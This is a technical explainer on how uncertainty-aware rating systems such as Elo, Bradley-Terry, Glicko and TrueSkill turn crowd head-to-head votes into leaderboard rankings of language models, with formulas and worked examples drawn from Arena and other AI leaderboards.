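# Uncertainty-aware rating systems for ranking AI models from crowd comparisons

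## How crowd votes become a ranking

A rating system turns the results of head-to-head contests into one number per competitor, so that the gap between two numbers predicts who is likely to win. Chess has used one for more than sixty years, and online games use them to pair players of similar skill. Since at least 2021, researchers have applied the same methods to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In each contest, a person reads two models' answers to the same question and votes for the better one. Many such votes produce a ranking.

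The ranking is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so two adjacent models may be in the wrong order by chance. Uncertainty-aware rating systems store an estimate of each competitor's strength and a measure of how far off that estimate may be. The best known are Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman designed for chess, and TrueSkill, which Microsoft built for its Xbox Live gaming service. Arena, the best-known public leaderboard for language models, instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical method, and calculates the uncertainty afterwards.

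### One battle, from prompt to vote

In each comparison, called a battle, a visitor to Arena's site types a prompt on any subject and in any language. The site picks two models, sends them the prompt and shows their answers side by side without the models' names. The visitor votes for one answer or for a tie. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the platform's method, also describes a "both are bad" button and the option for undecided visitors to keep chatting with the same two models before voting. After the vote, the site reveals the names and, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, draws new models for the next prompt.

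Chiang and colleagues asked people to compare answers instead of grading them because a large crowd has no common grading standard. One person might give an answer seven out of ten and another might give it nine, but both can say which of two answers they prefer.

Arena counts only votes cast before the models' names appear, according to its *FAQ*. The platform also discards conversations in which an answer reveals which model wrote it, and votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since March 2026 the site has turned about a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and that votes from these battles have counted since 12 May. These votes include no ties, because Arena drops the battle when the user skips the vote.

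Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed. Every battle must include at least one publicly available model, so the other can be an unreleased model under a code name.

The platform started as Chatbot Arena, a project of LMSYS, a research collective with roots at the University of California, Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presented the first leaderboard on 3 May 2023, ranking nine models on about 4,700 votes. The project got its own site, lmarena.ai, in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It became a company, LMArena, in spring 2025 and shortened its name to Arena on 28 January 2026. By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes across all its leaderboards, which now also cover images, video, web development and search. For text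 alone, Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 votes and 427 models on 22 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1,527, seven points ahead of the next model.

### The rating scale

Nine million votes sounds like enough to compare every model with every other directly. But 427 models make 90,951 pairs, which leaves about a hundred votes per pair on average, and the site has retired many older models that never met the newer ones. A plain win rate is no help either, since a model can earn a high one by facing weak opponents. Ratings get around both problems by assuming that one number per model explains all the results. The chance that model A beats model B then depends only on the difference between their ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$:

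$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

This is the logistic curve, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the ratings are the same. The 400 is a convention from chess that sets the scale, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

| Rating lead | Chance of winning a battle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 51% |
| 35 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
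| 400 | 91% |

Leads that look large on a leaderboard often reflect only a small difference in voter preference. On Arena's text list in November 2026, the first-place model led the fifteenth by 34 points, which means voters would prefer its answer in about 55 battles out of 100. Its seven-point lead over the second-place model corresponds to 51 out of 100.

Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 to every rating would change none of them. Each leaderboard therefore picks its own reference point, and a 1,500 on one can't be compared with a 1,500 on another.

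The curve also predicts results between models that have never met. Point leads add, which means that odds multiply. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, each lead is 100 points, and A should beat C 76% of the time. Where this chaining holds, a leaderboard can place a new model after battles with only a few others, but it can fail. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one and loses to another, and no set of ratings can reproduce that.

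### Elo and the order of the battles

Chatbot Arena first computed its ratings with Elo, the chess system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Every model starts at the same rating. After each battle the system compares the result $S_A$ (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) with the chance $E_A$ that the curve gave model A beforehand, and moves the rating by a share of the surprise:

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

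The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. The winner gains many more points for an upset than for an expected win. The constant $K$ sets the size of these changes; chess commonly uses 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

Suppose two models start at 1,000, $K$ is 32, and A wins two of their three battles. If A wins the first two, its rating goes to 1,016 and then to 1,030.5. The curve now gives A a 59% chance in the third battle, so the loss costs it 18.8 points and it ends at 1,011.7. If A loses first and then wins twice, it goes to 984, then 1,001.5, then 1,017.3. The votes are the same and the final lead is not:

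| Order of A's results | A's final rating | B's final rating | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| win, win, loss | 1,011.7 | 988.3 | 23.5 |
| win, loss, win | 1,014.7 | 985.3 | 29.3 |
| loss, win, win | 1,017.3 | 982.7 | 34.7 |

Elo gives later results more weight. If two models have one win each, the one that won last ends up about three points ahead, so the order of the votes alone decides their ranking.

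Elo counts recent results more heavily, which makes sense for chess players because they improve and decline. A language model with fixed weights does not change, so counting its recent votes more heavily only adds noise. If a model of constant strength always meets equally strong opponents with fixed, correct ratings, and $K$ is 32, its Elo rating keeps fluctuating around the true value with a standard deviation of about 53 points, however many battles it plays. Lowering $K$ to 4 reduces the standard deviation to about 19 points, but a new model then needs about 120 battles instead of 15 to cover half the distance to its proper rating. LMSYS ran into this trade-off when it tried to tune $K$ so that ratings would stay stable and new models could still climb quickly.

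In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) used simulations to measure how the order of battles affects ratings. They generated 1,000 results between two models, shuffled them repeatedly, and recomputed the ratings each time. The ratings were stable when the better model won 60% of battles, but when it won close to half, a single ordering could put the wrong model ahead, and larger values of $K$ made this worse. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 shuffles made them more stable. Close contests are normal at the top of a leaderboard, so the order of battles can affect the rankings readers look at first.

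Averaging ratings over shuffled battle orders removes the effect of order but not the chance variation in the sample of battles. Over 1,000 battles, a model with a true win rate of 51% wins fewer than half about a quarter of the time. In some three-model simulations, a model with an expected win rate of 51% against another was still rated below it after averaging over 100 shuffles.

### The Bradley-Terry model

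The Bradley-Terry model uses the same curve as Elo but ignores the order of the battles. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave it its standard form in 1952. Each competitor $i$ has a positive strength $\gamma_i$ and beats competitor $j$ with probability $\gamma_i / (\gamma_i + \gamma_j)$, so a competitor three times as strong as another wins three battles in four. Setting $R_i = 400 \log_{10} \gamma_i$ turns this into the rating formula above, so Bradley-Terry and Elo ratings make the same kind of prediction, though they are computed differently.

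Elo walks through the battles one at a time. A Bradley-Terry fit takes all of them at once and searches for the ratings under which the observed results are most probable. Write $p_b$ for the chance that the curve gives the first model in battle $b$, and $y_b$ for the result, 1 if that model won and 0 if it lost (a tie enters as one half). The quantity to maximize is the log-likelihood:

$$\ell(R) = \sum_{b} \left[\, y_b \log p_b + (1 - y_b) \log (1 - p_b) \,\right]$$

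Each battle contributes one term to the sum, and that term depends only on the result and the two models' ratings. The ratings are the same for every battle in the sum, whereas Elo updates them after each battle. The order of the battles therefore doesn't affect the sum or the ratings that maximize it.

At the maximum, each model's predicted wins, summed over its battles, equal its actual wins. So a model that won half its battles against strong opponents gets a higher rating than one that won half against weak ones. In the three-battle example, A won two of three, so its win probability must be two thirds, which means odds of two to one and a lead of 120 points, whatever the order of the battles. Elo's leads of 23 to 35 points were smaller because three steps of at most 32 points cannot move the ratings far from their common start.

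The two methods are still closely related. Each Elo update takes one small step to increase the log-likelihood of the latest battle, and the system never revisits that step. Arena describes its own online variant this way and counts its lack of convergence as a drawback but also as a benefit, because the scores can follow changes in the votes.

A model that has won every battle has no finite best rating, because a higher rating always makes the results slightly more probable. The usual remedy is a small penalty on extreme values. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which follows standard leaderboard practice, uses a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared strengths. The battles must also link all the models, directly or through other models, because the fit cannot place unconnected groups on one scale.

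Chiang and colleagues correct for the site showing some pairs far more often than others by weighting each battle by the inverse of the probability that the site chose that pair. The weighted ratings estimate the result of a schedule in which every pair meets equally often. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true, the weights would make no difference on average. But the model is an approximation, so without the weights the ratings would fit the results of heavily sampled pairs more closely than the rest.

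LMSYS announced its switch from Elo to Bradley-Terry in a blog post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), on 7 December 2023. Elo lets two chess players update their ratings after each game without consulting everyone else's results. The leaderboard did not need this, because LMSYS had the full record of battles and most of the models were static. LMSYS had previously averaged Elo ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the votes. This gave steady scores, but the confidence intervals from the same shuffles were too wide, because they measured how much a single Elo run varied with the order of the votes. The switch barely changed the ranking but improved the uncertainty estimates, with visibly wider intervals for new models with few votes.

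The new method assumes that a model's strength is constant, so it must treat a changed model as a new competitor. LMSYS therefore split GPT-4 into its March and June 2023 versions, which scored 1,201 and 1,152 respectively. LMSYS could not tell how much of the 49-point gap came from the models themselves, how much from a shift in the voters, and how much from the March version having left the site before newer rivals arrived. It put the March version back online to collect fresh votes.

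Arena still uses the Bradley-Terry model, with extra terms for factors such as answer formatting. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* introduced the public package that contains the code.

### The standard error of a rating

The same log-likelihood shows how precise a rating is. If it falls off steeply on both sides of its peak, the votes rule out most other values; if it is flat, many ratings explain the votes about equally well. The second derivative measures this curvature. Let $s = 400/\ln 10 \approx 173.7$, the factor that converts natural logarithms of strength into rating points. One battle with win probability $p$ adds $p(1-p)/s^2$ to the curvature in a model's rating, provided that the opponent's rating is already well known. Against equally strong opponents $p$ is one half and $p(1-p)$ is a quarter, so $n$ battles add up to $n/(4s^2)$. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate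 and the true rating, is one over the square root of that:

$$SE = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

After 1,000 battles, this gives a standard error of 11.0 points. A 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true rating in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the vote, extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or about 21.5 points. A rougher calculation also gives a standard error of about 11 points. The win rate over 1,000 battles between evenly matched models has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and near the middle of the curve one percentage point corresponds to about seven rating points.

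The interval narrows with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many. Comparing two models takes more votes still, because both ratings are uncertain. Each model would need about 19,000 battles for a seven-point lead, such as the one at the top of Arena's text list in November 2026, to reach 1.96 standard errors of the difference. A's 120-point lead after three battles has a standard error of about 213 points, so we can conclude almost nothing from the three votes.

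Lopsided battles are less informative because an expected win hardly narrows down the rating. After 1,000 battles, the standard error is 12.9 against opponents 200 points weaker and 19.1 against opponents 400 points weaker. Chiang and colleagues therefore steered votes toward pairs of similar strength. Uncertainty in the opponents' ratings also widens the interval, but the simple formula leaves this out.

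The formula still gives figures of about the right size. On a public set of Arena votes, LMArena's package gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1,124, with an interval from 1,118 to 1,131. Under the formula, an interval that narrow takes roughly 11,000 even battles. On the same votes, Grok 4's interval was 15 points either way, which corresponds to about 2,100 even battles.

### What a plain Bradley-Terry fit leaves out

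The Bradley-Terry model's standard errors are computed after the fit and don't affect the ratings, so a 120-point lead after three battles looks the same as one after three thousand unless the reader checks the interval. Glicko and TrueSkill track uncertainty from battle to battle. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes Glicko as adding a rating deviation to each Elo-style rating, and TrueSkill as representing skill as a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation. In both systems, a result moves an uncertain rating a long way but barely moves one based on thousands of battles.

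A plain fit also gives each model a single fixed strength. That suits a model whose weights anyone can download and check better than a commercial service, where the company can change the model without notice, as LMSYS acknowledged when it switched to this method. Glicko allows for change by increasing the rating deviation between rating periods, so an old estimate gradually counts for less.

The Bradley-Terry formula covers only wins and losses, so the leaderboard counts each tie as half a win and half a loss. It therefore treats two models that tie in a hundred battles the same as two that evenly split a hundred decisive votes, although the first pair may be giving interchangeable answers and the second pair very different ones. TrueSkill treats a draw as a separate outcome, which it predicts when two performances are close enough.

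## Rating deviations in Glicko and TrueSkill

Glicko and TrueSkill give each model a rating and a standard deviation before its first battle, then update both after each battle. Both systems use a Bayesian method that starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the model's possible strengths. Each result shifts that distribution toward the strengths that make the result most likely.

Elo gives each player a rating but no measure of its uncertainty. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, considered this Elo's fundamental weakness, because a system that treats all ratings as equally precise never lets a well-established one settle. He noted that ratings on some online chess servers swung wildly within a couple of hours of play. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess-playing language models, Glicko-2, a later version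 of Glicko, is statistically preferable to Elo when games are few, and the two systems tend to give similar ratings once there are many.

### How Glicko updates a rating

Glickman devised Glicko in the mid-1990s. It describes a player by a rating $r$ and a rating deviation, RD, which is the standard deviation of a normal distribution centred on $r$. A new player conventionally starts at 1,500 with an RD of 350, so under the model their true rating has a 95% probability of being between 814 and 2,186.

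Results enter in batches, each covering a rating period such as a month. Suppose that in one period a model meets opponents with ratings $r_j$ and deviations $RD_j$, and that its results $s_j$ are 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a draw. Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, a description of his entry in a chess-rating contest, restates the calculation. It starts with a discount for each opponent's uncertainty:

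$$g(RD_j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 3q^2 RD_j^2/\pi^2}}, \qquad q = \frac{\ln 10}{400} \approx 0.00576$$

The constants look arbitrary but amount to comparing the opponent's RD with 315 points, the standard deviation of the luck in a single battle under the logistic curve. The discount $g$ is 1 for an opponent whose rating is exact, 0.97 for one with an RD of 76, and 0.67 for a newcomer with an RD of 350. It also shrinks the rating gap in the expected result, which moves the prediction toward 50%:

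$$E_j = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-g(RD_j)(r - r_j)/400}}$$

The next quantity, $d^2$, measures how much the period's battles reveal:

$$\frac{1}{d^2} = q^2 \sum_j g(RD_j)^2\, E_j (1 - E_j)$$

Apart from the discount, this is the curvature that gave the Bradley-Terry standard error, because $q$ is one over the factor $s$ used there. So $d$ is the standard error that these battles would produce on their own. The new deviation and rating are then

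$$\frac{1}{RD'^2} = \frac{1}{RD^2} + \frac{1}{d^2}, \qquad r' = r + q\,RD'^2 \sum_j g(RD_j)\,(s_j - E_j)$$

The left-hand formula adds the information in the old rating to the information in the new battles. The results $s_j$ do not appear in it, so twenty battles reduce the RD by the same amount whether the model wins or loses them all.

The right-hand formula is Elo's update with $q\,RD'^2$ in place of the constant $K$. For a newcomer's first battle against an equal opponent whose rating is exact, that factor is 350. After 20 such battles it is 32, and after 1,000 it is 0.7. Glicko ratings therefore move quickly at first and become steadier as battles accumulate, whereas Elo's constant $K$ is a compromise between fast placement and steady ratings.

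| Battles so far | RD | Points for beating an equal opponent | Same win under Elo, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 175 | 16 |
| 20 | 76 | 16 | 16 |
| 100 | 35 | 3.4 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.35 | 16 |

The two sides of a battle no longer gain and lose the same amount. If a model rated 1,500 with an RD of 30 beats a newcomer, the newcomer loses 175 points and the winner gains 1.7. The winner would have gained 2.6 if the opponent's rating of 1,500 had been known exactly. Glickman illustrates the asymmetry with an invented chess tournament of eight players. One player, rated 2,255 with an RD of 200, scores half a point from six games and loses 204 rating points in the first pass of the calculation. Another, rated 2,250 with an RD of 50, scores one and a half points and loses 18 rating points.

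Uncertainty also pulls predictions about future battles toward 50%. Glickman's approximation for the expected score multiplies the rating difference by $g\big(\sqrt{RD_i^2 + RD_j^2}\big)$, which combines both players' deviations. A 200-point lead gives a 76% chance of winning if both ratings are exact, but 68% if one of them has an RD of 350.

The RD also grows with the time between rating periods, up to a cap of 350. Glicko-2 adds a volatility parameter that raises the RD after erratic results.

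### A newcomer's first 20 battles

For example, a model might start at 1,500 with an RD of 350 and win 14 of 20 battles against well-measured opponents rated 1,500. Its expected score in each battle is one half, so $1/d^2$ is $20 \times 0.25 \times q^2$, or 0.000166. The prior adds $1/350^2$, or 0.000008. The new RD is the inverse square root of the sum, about 76. The model won four more battles than expected, and each adds $q \times 76^2 \approx 33$ points, so its new rating is 1,632.

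A Bradley-Terry fit that takes the opponents' ratings as given puts the model at 1,647, since 14 wins and 6 losses mean odds of 7 to 3. Two effects make up the 15-point gap. The prior accounts for about 8 points, because it makes extreme strengths less likely and so pulls the estimate toward 1,500, which statisticians call shrinkage. With Glicko's prior, the exact most probable rating is 1,639.

The other 7 points arise because Glicko calculates the slope and curvature of the log-likelihood only at the old rating, then estimates the peak in a single step by assuming the curvature stays constant. But the curvature weakens as the model's rating moves away from its opponents' ratings, so the true peak is farther from the old rating than this estimate.

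The size of each effect depends on how far the newcomer's results are from an even split:

| Result against opponents at 1,500 | Bradley-Terry | Full search with Glicko's prior | Glicko | Glicko's RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 wins in 20 | 1,647 | 1,639 | 1,632 | 76 |
| 18 wins in 20 | 1,882 | 1,840 | 1,765 | 76 |
| 550 wins in 1,000 | 1,535 | 1,535 | 1,535 | 11 |
| 900 wins in 1,000 | 1,882 | 1,881 | 1,778 | 11 |

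With 550 wins in 1,000 battles, the methods agree, and the RD of 11 matches the Bradley-Terry standard error. In the last row, a strong newcomer that wins 900 of 1,000 battles ends up about 100 points too low, even though its RD is only 11. More votes make the prior negligible, but they do not correct the error from the shortcut if they all enter in a single rating period. A leaderboard that adds a flagship model at the average rating and updates once a month would have this problem.

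Shorter rating periods fix this, because each update then starts from a rating closer to the truth. *ChessArena* (2025), a leaderboard on which language models play chess, updates after every game. With updates this frequent, the order of the battles affects the ratings again, as it did with Elo. If a newcomer rated 1,500 beats an opponent with the same rating and then loses to it, the newcomer ends at 1,491. If it loses first, it ends at 1,509. If both battles fall in one period, it stays at 1,500. The 18-point difference between the two orders is small next to an RD of about 200, and later battles reduce it.

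Glicko also uses the opponents' ratings from before the period began. If an opponent turns out to be much stronger than its old rating suggested, a model that lost to it still loses as many points as if the old rating were right. Glickman's contest entry partly corrects this by running the update twice, the second time with the opponents' new ratings. In his tournament example, the player who fell from 2,255 to 2,051 in the first pass recovers to 2,075 in the second. A Bradley-Terry fit in effect repeats such passes until the ratings stop changing.

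### How strong the prior is

A prior with an RD of 350 counts for about as much as one battle, because the standard error of a rating after $n$ evenly matched battles is $347/\sqrt{n}$. It therefore moves the estimate by 8 points after 20 ordinary results and by a small fraction of a point after 1,000.

The small penalty that leaderboards put on extreme Bradley-Terry strengths shrinks ratings as Glicko does, because subtracting a multiple of the squared log-strength from the log-likelihood is equivalent to assuming a normal prior. If strengths are in natural logarithms and the log-likelihood is summed over all battles, a multiple of 0.01 corresponds to a prior standard deviation of about 1,230 points, and a multiple of 0.12 corresponds to Glicko's 350 points. After a newcomer wins all three of its games against opponents rated 1,500, Glicko rates it 1,762 with an RD of 174, while an unpenalized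 Bradley-Terry fit gives it no finite rating.

Choosing the centre of the prior is harder. When Glickman tuned his contest entry on chess data, the best starting rating for an unrated player was 1,946, with an RD of 250. New language models are often stronger than most models already listed, so a prior centred on the average of all models ever listed would pull a new flagship's rating down. A leaderboard could centre the prior on recent models or on the maker's previous model, but then the starting rating would partly reflect the company's reputation.

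### TrueSkill's skill belief

*TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, 2006) extended the idea to team games and contests with more than two sides. It represents the belief about player $i$'s skill as a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. In each game, a player's performance is their skill plus random noise with standard deviation $\beta$, and the better performance wins. The formulas below leave out the separate rule for draws.

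On Xbox Live, a new player started with $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 25/3 \approx 8.33$, and $\beta$ was half of $\sigma$, about 4.17. If both skills are known exactly, a player whose skill is higher by $\beta$ wins 76% of the time, the same as a player with a 200-point lead in Glicko. TrueSkill's starting deviation therefore equals about 400 Glicko points, close to Glicko's own starting value of 350.

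*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the update for a game between two players in closed form. When $i$ beats $j$, the winner's new mean $\mu_i'$ and new deviation $\sigma_i'$ follow from these formulas:

$$\mu_i' = \mu_i + v(t)\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{c}, \qquad \frac{\sigma_i'^2}{\sigma_i^2} = 1 - w(t)\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{c^2}$$

$$c = \sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}, \qquad t = \frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{c}, \qquad v(t) = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}, \qquad w(t) = v(t)\,\big(v(t) + t\big)$$

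Here $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The loser's mean falls by $\sigma_j^2\, v(t)/c$, and its deviation shrinks by the same rule with $\sigma_j$ in place of $\sigma_i$. Since $c$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two performances, $t$ is the winner's lead in units of $c$. The factor $v(t)$ is close to zero when the win was expected (large $t$) and large when it was an upset (negative $t$).

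When two new models meet, $c = \sqrt{34.7 + 69.4 + 69.4} \approx 13.2$ and $t = 0$, so $v = 0.798$ and $w = 0.637$. The winner's mean rises by $69.4/13.2 \times 0.798 \approx 4.2$, to 29.2, and the loser's falls to 20.8. Both deviations shrink from 8.33 to 7.2. The winner now has a 76% chance of winning a rematch. If the same model wins again, its mean rises by another 1.8. If it loses, its mean drops by 5.7 and it falls behind the other model, 23.5 to 26.5, although each has won once. TrueSkill updates after every game and does not revise earlier updates, so its ratings depend on the order of the battles, as Elo's do.

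In TrueSkill, an upset also reduces the deviation more than an expected win does. After the rematch, $\sigma$ is 6.1 if the underdog wins and 6.6 if the favourite wins. In Glicko, the results have no effect on the RD.

A newcomer's deviation shrinks faster against an established opponent than against another newcomer, because when both ratings are uncertain, an unexpected result could be due to an error in either one. If a newcomer beats an established model with $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the newcomer's mean rises by 5.4 and its deviation falls to 6.3, while the established model's mean falls by 0.02.

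### Teams and many-sided games

The arithmetic is this short only when two single players meet. TrueSkill treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances, so one team result updates several skills. When more than two sides compete, the finishing order implies one comparison between each pair of neighbours. Beating the second-placed player is stronger evidence of skill if that player also beat a strong third-placed player, so each comparison affects what the others imply.

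Herbrich and colleagues represent a game as a network that links skills to individual performances, then to team performances, then to the differences between neighbouring teams. Their message-passing algorithm sends a mean and a variance along each link and repeats until these values stop changing. A result such as "this difference is positive" cuts off one side of a normal distribution, and what remains is no longer normal. The algorithm replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, and $v$ and $w$ come from this step. In their experiments, the algorithm never took more than twice as long as Elo.

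This machinery is useful when several models compete at once or play on teams, but it adds nothing to the closed-form formula for a battle between two answers.

### The conservative score

A leaderboard has to sort models by a single number, but Glicko and TrueSkill describe each model's skill with two, a mean and a deviation. Sorting by the mean ($r$ in Glicko, $\mu$ in TrueSkill) uses the deviation only indirectly, through its effect on the size of past updates. Two models with the same mean therefore tie, even if one has played ten battles and the other ten thousand.

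To account for uncertainty, Herbrich and colleagues rank players by a conservative score, $\mu - 3\sigma$. Under a normal belief, a player's true skill lies above this score with probability 99.87%. A newcomer's score is 0, since $25 - 3 \times 8.33 \approx 0$, and a player needs results that raise the mean and narrow the deviation to rank near the top. After the first game between two newcomers, the winner's score is 7.6 and the loser's is −0.8.

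The conservative score favours models with many battles. The newcomer with 14 wins in 20 has a rating of 1,632 and an RD of 76, while the model with 550 wins in 1,000 has a rating of 1,535 and an RD of 11. If these ratings and RDs are taken at face value, the newcomer has about a 90% probability of being the stronger model, but its conservative score is 1,405 and the other model's is 1,502. This order results from the multiple of 3, and the newcomer would come first with any multiple below 1.5.

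Whether that is a fault depends on what the list is for. Someone choosing a model today might reasonably want the one most likely to be better, while a site that wants to keep lucky newcomers off the top has a reason to rank the proven model higher. But the rule also favors models with more battles. If two models are equally strong, one with 10,000 battles gets a conservative score about 22 points higher than one with 1,000, because three times the RD is about 10 points for the first and 33 for the second. Only 34 points cover the top fifteen models on Arena's list, so a site with a list that tight could move a model up several places by showing it more often if it ranked by this score.

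### Why some AI leaderboards chose TrueSkill

LLM Stats' *How we measure AI* (2026) makes the most use of the conservative score. Users see the answers of four randomly chosen models without their names and pick one. The site updates every model's $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with TrueSkill after each match and publishes only $\mu - 3\sigma$. LLM Stats says that a model on a winning streak has a large $\sigma$, so its published score stays low until it has played enough matches. The site uses this score for all its rankings, from its main index to the lists for images, video and code. LLM Stats describes the score as a lower bound at 99.7% confidence, but that figure is for a range of three deviations on both sides of the mean.

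*TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses TrueSkill to rate language models that play each other and people in more than 57 text-based games, from negotiation to bluffing. Guertler and colleagues had evaluated 283 models online, each starting with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3, and they pooled all human players into a single entry called "Humanity". They chose TrueSkill because it rates both teams and individuals, takes any number of players, and handles the uncertainty of new entrants. In their experiments it also reached a reliable estimate faster than Elo. The first two reasons are enough for a site with team games and many-player games, since Elo and Bradley-Terry compare only two sides.

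In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had six models write questions for one another over 50 rounds, each about the output of a piece of code. They wanted a system that tracked the uncertainty in each model's skill, and they reported $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for all six. The ratings moved a lot in the early rounds, when most results were surprising, and then settled. In a further test, they added the two strongest models to an established group, and the order of the others stayed the same.

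Their small deviations deserve some caution. Each comparison was between two models' accuracies on the same question, with a draw if they were within 0.05 of each other. Six models' accuracies on a question therefore yielded 15 pairwise results. TrueSkill treats these overlapping results as independent evidence, so $\sigma$ shrinks too quickly.

*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), which ranks models by having them debate each other, chose TrueSkill over Bradley-Terry because its scores were more stable. Adding one new model moved DeepSeek V3's score from 1,963 to 1,981 under Bradley-Terry, but only from 492.0 to 489.4 under TrueSkill. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two scores are on different scales, and adding 18 points to every Bradley-Terry score would not change any prediction. TrueSkill scores are also stable partly because the algorithm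 never revisits old results. If debates with the new model show that an earlier opponent was stronger than it seemed, a Bradley-Terry fit corrects the ratings of every model that debated that opponent, but TrueSkill does not.

### Choosing the next battle

The deviation also shows where the next vote would help most. A newcomer's first thousand battles lower its RD from 350 to 11, and the next thousand lower it only to 8. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends using $\sigma$ to identify the models that need more data.

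On Xbox Live, TrueSkill picked opponents by a match quality, which is the chance of a draw relative to the highest chance possible:

$$\text{quality} = \sqrt{\frac{2\beta^2}{2\beta^2 + \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_i - \mu_j)^2}{2\,(2\beta^2 + \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)}\right)$$

Herbrich and colleagues argued that good matches are also the most informative ones, because a match is good when its outcome is unpredictable. That holds for the gap between the means, but larger deviations lower a match's quality while making its result more informative. Two newcomers have a match quality of 0.45, and their battle cuts both deviations by 14%. Two equal models with a $\sigma$ of 0.5 have a match quality of 0.99, and their battle cuts both deviations by 0.2%. The second match is better for players who want a close game, but leaderboard operators who want to learn about their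 models should prefer the first.

Active sampling chooses the comparisons expected to reduce uncertainty most. *GitRanking* (Sas, Capiluppi and colleagues, 2022) used it to rank 301 GitHub topic labels by how general or specific they are. An algorithm called ASAP picked each comparison using TrueSkill's current estimates and their uncertainties. The 301 labels make 45,150 pairs, far too many to compare by hand, but placing a new label took only about 15 comparisons.

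Match results can guide the choice of opponents without a rating deviation. *Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou et al., 2025) places new language models in a ranked list by binary search, with the other models as judges. A newcomer first plays the model in the middle of the list, then the one in the middle of the upper or lower half, depending on the result, and so on. For a list of 66 models this takes about six steps. The newcomer then plays its nearest neighbours, two above and two below, until its position stops changing. Most of its battles are therefore close, and close battles are the most informative for a rating.

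Chiang and colleagues tried a rule of this kind for Chatbot Arena. It chose each pair $a$ with a probability proportional to the expected narrowing of that pair's confidence interval after one more vote:

$$P(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a + 1}}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of votes the pair already has and $\hat\Sigma_a$ is their estimated variance. A pair with four times as many votes as another, and the same variance, is about an eighth as likely to be chosen. They fitted ratings to 213,576 real votes, then simulated new votes from those ratings. Random choice needed 6,800 votes to estimate every pair's win rate to a given precision, and the adaptive rule needed 4,400. To estimate the ratings, random choice needed 17,200 votes and the adaptive rule 16,400, a saving of only 5%. The rule targets win rates, which depend mostly on a pair's own votes,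 while a rating draws on all of a model's battles, so it probably matters less which pairs supply them.

Arena now stays close to uniform sampling. Under its published policy, a public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience, and at least 20% of battles pit two public models against each other. Some votes therefore go to lopsided pairs, which matters far less for a site with millions of votes than for a small benchmark that pays for each judgment.

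### Ratings after chosen battles

If earlier results decide which models play next, the votes are no longer a random sample, and this can bias a simple average. Suppose a leaderboard gives each new model 10 battles against equally strong opponents, then gives 90 more to those that won at least five and drops the rest. The measured win rate of a model whose true win rate is 50% then averages 44.5%, which corresponds to a rating 39 points too low. The average is too low because the extra battles pull lucky early scores back toward 50%, while models with an unlucky start are dropped and keep their low scores.

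The inverse-probability weights that Chiang and colleagues use can remove this bias by giving more weight to votes on pairs that the rule disfavours. The intervals for the win rates require that every pair always keeps some minimum chance of being drawn and that these chances eventually stabilise. The trial just described breaks the first condition because a dropped model is never drawn again, and weighting cannot replace the missing votes. Arena relies on these weights for its claim that its scores stay unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities. The weights also reduce precision, since a few heavily weighted votes can dominate a rare pair's estimate.

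Glicko and TrueSkill need no weights as long as their assumptions hold. Given the ratings, the votes have the same probability whether the pairs were chosen at random or based on earlier results, so the update formula is the same. If the prior matches the models that enter the leaderboard, the resulting rating distributions stay correct on average. A model dropped after 10 battles would also keep an RD of about 105, which shows that its rating is only a rough estimate.

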